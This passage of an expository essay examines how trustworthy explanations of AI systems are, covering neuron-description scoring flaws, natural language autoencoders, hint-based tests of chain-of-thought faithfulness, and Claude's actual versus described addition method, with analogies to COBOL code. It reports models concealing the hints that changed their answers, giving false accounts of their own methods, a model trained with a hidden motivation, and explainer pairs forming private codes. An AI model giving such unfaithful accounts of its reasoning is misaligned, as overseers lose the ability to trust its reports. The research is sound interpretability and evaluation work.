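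Even the high scores were unreliable. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, used new sentences to test 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. Only 64% of the phrases that fit a description activated the neuron, and only half of the phrases that activated the neuron fit the description. A neuron described as responding to days of the week was active for Wednesday in one sentence but not for Thursday in another. The standard was strict, since even a very weak activation counted. But among these 300, descriptions with higher original scores did no better on the new test.

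Huang and colleagues use an example to show how a false description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000," and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001." The original method scored each description on ten excerpts, five with high activations and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in 100 contains "2001," the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is

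1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

The other 95% of the time, the random excerpts won't reveal the error. A late-fee summary could pass a thousand random tests for the same reason. In both cases, the remedy is to choose the test cases deliberately. Huang and colleagues wrote sentences containing phrases that the description covered, much as a tester chooses a balance just above the limit.

The researchers also tested whether the network used the neurons as described. A COBOL program may calculate a field that no later step reads, and a neuron's activation can be just as irrelevant to the output. In their illustrative example, the network receives the prompt "The year after 2023 is," and a tester replaces a neuron's activation with the one it had for the year 2000. If the network relies on that neuron to represent the year, it should output 2001.

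The researchers ran tests of this kind on tasks such as converting miles to kilometers and naming a country's capital. In most of them, changing the neurons that GPT-4's descriptions picked out had about as much effect as changing random ones. Part of the problem may be that single neurons are the wrong units to describe. They found no task in which changing one neuron was enough to change the network's answer as expected.

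### A high score without reading the description

Researchers now more often describe *features*, patterns of activity across many neurons that a tool called a sparse autoencoder extracts. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), the average score from predicting activations ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 on a small model, depending on the collection of text. These averages look fairly stable, but individual features' scores were not. When the team drew a new random sample from the same text, the ten highest-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. Somebody who picks the best-explained features for a safety check may therefore be picking features that scored well by chance.

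Another method, called *fuzzing*, marks some tokens in an excerpt and asks a model whether they match the description. Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that the number of marks often revealed the correct answer. In one widely used collection of tests, the software marked a fixed number of tokens in every excerpt that should get the answer "no," and usually fewer in the others. Counting the marks and comparing the total with this fixed number gave the right answer 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions. Even when the fixed number had to be inferred from the marks, this method was right 90.5% of the time.

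Chen then removed such clues and had a model predict activations for 49 features. The predictions' correlation with the real activations was 0.331 when each feature had its own description and 0.013 after he swapped descriptions between features. So the descriptions contained real information, though their original scores were poor evidence of it. He didn't show that published rankings of features were wrong.

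Owners of COBOL systems could use the same swap as a control. A bank that uses a model to judge explanations can give it the explanation of one COBOL paragraph alongside the code of another. If the model still gives a high score, the score doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true.

### Rebuilding a network's activity from words

AI laboratories also use a form of round-trip test on neural networks. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), one copy of a model turns a set of activations into English, and another copy tries to rebuild the activations from the English alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

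Anthropic tested the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motivation, which led to odd habits such as putting chocolate into every recipe. An AI auditor that could read the explanations identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without them, even with other tools. The explanations helped, but the auditor still failed in most attempts.

Some of the explanations were false. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket," which wasn't in the text the model had read. Anyone can catch that error by searching the text. Claims about the model's internal reasoning are harder to check, such as the suggestion that Claude recognized 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark as tests. The rate was below 1% in the ordinary conversations that Anthropic examined, so the explanations reflect some difference between the two. Claude may have suspected it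 was being tested, or the benchmark problems may just look like tests. Anthropic therefore looks for repeated themes instead of relying on single claims, and tries to confirm them by other methods.

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the explanation is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that when researchers trained the explaining and rebuilding models together, the pair developed private codes. A false phrase could help the second model rebuild the right activations because both models had learned to use it that way. A bank can reduce this risk by having another company's model rebuild its COBOL, since the two models haven't trained together. This is harder to do with activations, because an ordinary language model can't turn a description into another network's activations without training.

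In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that more training made explanations more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also added unsupported details. They propose a different training signal that limits the increase in unsupported details.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by using a model judge to reward true claims and penalize false ones during a short final stage of training. When they used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague.

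### Does a model report what changed its answer?

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader may take that text for an account of how they reached the answer. Researchers test whether the account is faithful by asking a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, so a faithful account should mention the hint.

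According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and found that models followed cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, without mentioning them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) extended the test to six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

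Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the wrong answer in an earlier conversation, and an answer key supposedly obtained without permission. The models switched to the hinted answer in about 10,000 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, classified the written reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of the cases it assessed. The rate was 79.4% for the answer key but only 35.5% for the claim about an earlier conversation.

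Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words that referred to the hint. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint, according to the judge | Reasoning contains the words | Final answer contains the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
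| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The two models whose written reasoning was best almost never mentioned the hint in their answers, so somebody who saw only the answers would rank the models very differently. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which also tested 12 such models, reports that 55.4% of the affected responses mentioned the hint only in the reasoning and 11.8% didn't mention it anywhere.

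These percentages depend on how researchers count. A second method, which accepted any response containing certain keywords and sent the rest to three model judges, put Young's overall rate at 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For the professor's opinion, the two methods gave 97.3% and 53.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% is much higher than the 39% in the earlier study, and Young thinks his more explicit hints are part of the reason.

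Each model answered each question only once without a hint, so a few of the switches may have happened by chance. In those cases, a faithful account wouldn't mention the hint. The test also covers only causes that researchers plant, so a model that mentions the professor could still give a false account of everything else.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A model can get the right answer but describe a method it didn't use. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. It found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

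The school method also gives 95, so no test of the model's sums could show that its explanation was false. The researchers had to look inside the model. Independent work makes it more believable that models don't add the way schools teach. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models and concluded that they represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral and add by manipulating the spiral. They didn't test how the models describe their own methods.

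Researchers can test an explanation of how a neural network reached an answer by changing the activity inside the network. When Anthropic researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found activity representing Texas partway through the calculation. Replacing it with the activity for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

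Such evidence is slow to gather and incomplete. In 2025, analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work, and Anthropic warned that its method captured only a fraction of the computation. The gaps make negative results hard to interpret. In one case, Claude wrote that it had calculated a cosine, and the researchers found no trace of the calculation. Claude probably didn't do it, but it could have happened in the part of the computation that the method missed.

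### From old code to other systems

Errors in explanations of old code are a reason for caution about explanations of other systems. The argument runs as follows:

1. Old code is a favorable case. People can read it, run it again on the same input, and test an explanation claim by claim.
2. Plausible errors survive even there when nobody runs the tests.
3. Neural networks, and models' own reasoning in particular, are harder to test.
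4. The main reason to trust an explanation that nobody has checked is the explainer's record on similar ones that somebody did check.
5. That record is harder to build, and easier to misread, when the systems are harder to test.
6. So an unchecked AI explanation of a network deserves less trust than an unchecked explanation of old code.

The conclusion needs premise 4 because it makes no difference that one explanation is easier to check if nobody checks either. The two explanations could be equally accurate, but checking helps people learn how accurate the explainer is. The rule that counted marks supports premise 5, because researchers had been using a score that a program could earn without reading the explanation.

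Premise 1 is true of some old code. A bank that has already switched off its mainframe can't rerun its old code, and Blain's proof tool could handle almost none of the business code he tried. Some neural networks are easier to check than such code. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) fully verified a small network that adds whole numbers, including how it handles rare cases. But they trained the network to meet that standard, and nobody has verified a commercial language model in the same way.

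There is good evidence for premise 2 if it claims only that some errors survive review, not how many. In the study by Staats and colleagues, student reviewers accepted at least a quarter of the false statements about short programs. But there is no error rate for current models on COBOL to compare with the one for networks.

### Can't people rerun and alter networks too?

One objection to premise 3 is that researchers routinely rerun and alter networks. A company with its own copy of a model can record every number inside it and replace any of them. This table compares an old program with the two kinds of system that AI explanations now cover.

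| | Old COBOL program | Part of a neural network | A model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reruns | Yes, while the system and its data survive | Yes, or nearly, with a private copy and fixed settings | Often not, if another company runs the model and can change it |
| Readable parts | Yes, although names may mislead | The numbers are visible, but their meaning isn't | The text is readable, but the computation behind it isn't |
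| Known intent | Sometimes, from tickets, laws or former staff | No, because nobody designed the part | Partly, since developers choose the training goals |
| Ability to intervene | Yes, by changing the input or the code | Yes, by replacing activations | Users can change the prompt, and developers can also change activations |
| Is the explainer also the system explained? | No | Usually not, though it may be a copy | Yes |

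The objection is right about claims that concern only behavior. Suppose a bank replaces its late-fee job with a neural network, and somebody claims that the network charges no fee on accounts 30 or fewer days late. The bank can test this claim on random accounts exactly as it would for a COBOL program, and the 3/n rule applies.

It is less persuasive for claims about reasons. Suppose the bank also uses a language model to decide on overdrafts, and the model's explanation for refusing a customer is low income. If the bank raises the income in the application and the model then approves the overdraft, income mattered. If the model still refuses, the explanation may be false, or there may have been two reasons, each enough for a refusal. A programmer could look for a second IF statement in COBOL code, but with a network the bank would have to guess what the other reason might be and test each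 guess.

Claims about mechanism are even harder to check, because a tester first has to find the part of the network the claim describes, and the wording may be too vague for that. Huang and colleagues quote a description of a neuron as responding to "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods." It isn't clear whether a question mark should activate this neuron, so two testers could reach opposite verdicts from the same result. Premise 3 is therefore true of most claims about reasons and mechanisms, but not of claims about behavior alone.

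### Do newer models explain themselves better?

Another objection is that these failures come from older models. The best evidence for it is in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their explanations of decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, helped other models predict the decision in a similar case. To measure how much, the researchers divided the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

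(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, the explanation would have provided 10 of the 30 missing percentage points, or 33%. The actual results ranged from 11% to 37%.

A model's explanations of its own decisions were also more useful than explanations written by other models that had made the same decisions, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. An AI explaining a COBOL program would lack this possible advantage, because the program can't explain itself and the AI is an outsider to it.

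But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to get the next decision wrong. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The smallest models' explanations misled the predictors most often, up to 15.1% of the time. Rates for the leading companies' models ranged from 5.8% to 8.8%, and larger models weren't consistently better. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 7.8%, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest at 5.8%.

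These models are about a year old, and newer ones may well do better, but a better score on planted hints would not be enough to show it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that such tests stop working as models improve, because researchers have nothing to look for in a model's explanation once it no longer falls for the hint. Even a perfect score for predicting a model's decisions would leave claims about how it reaches them untested, since anyone who believes that Claude carries the 1 when adding will still predict every correct sum.
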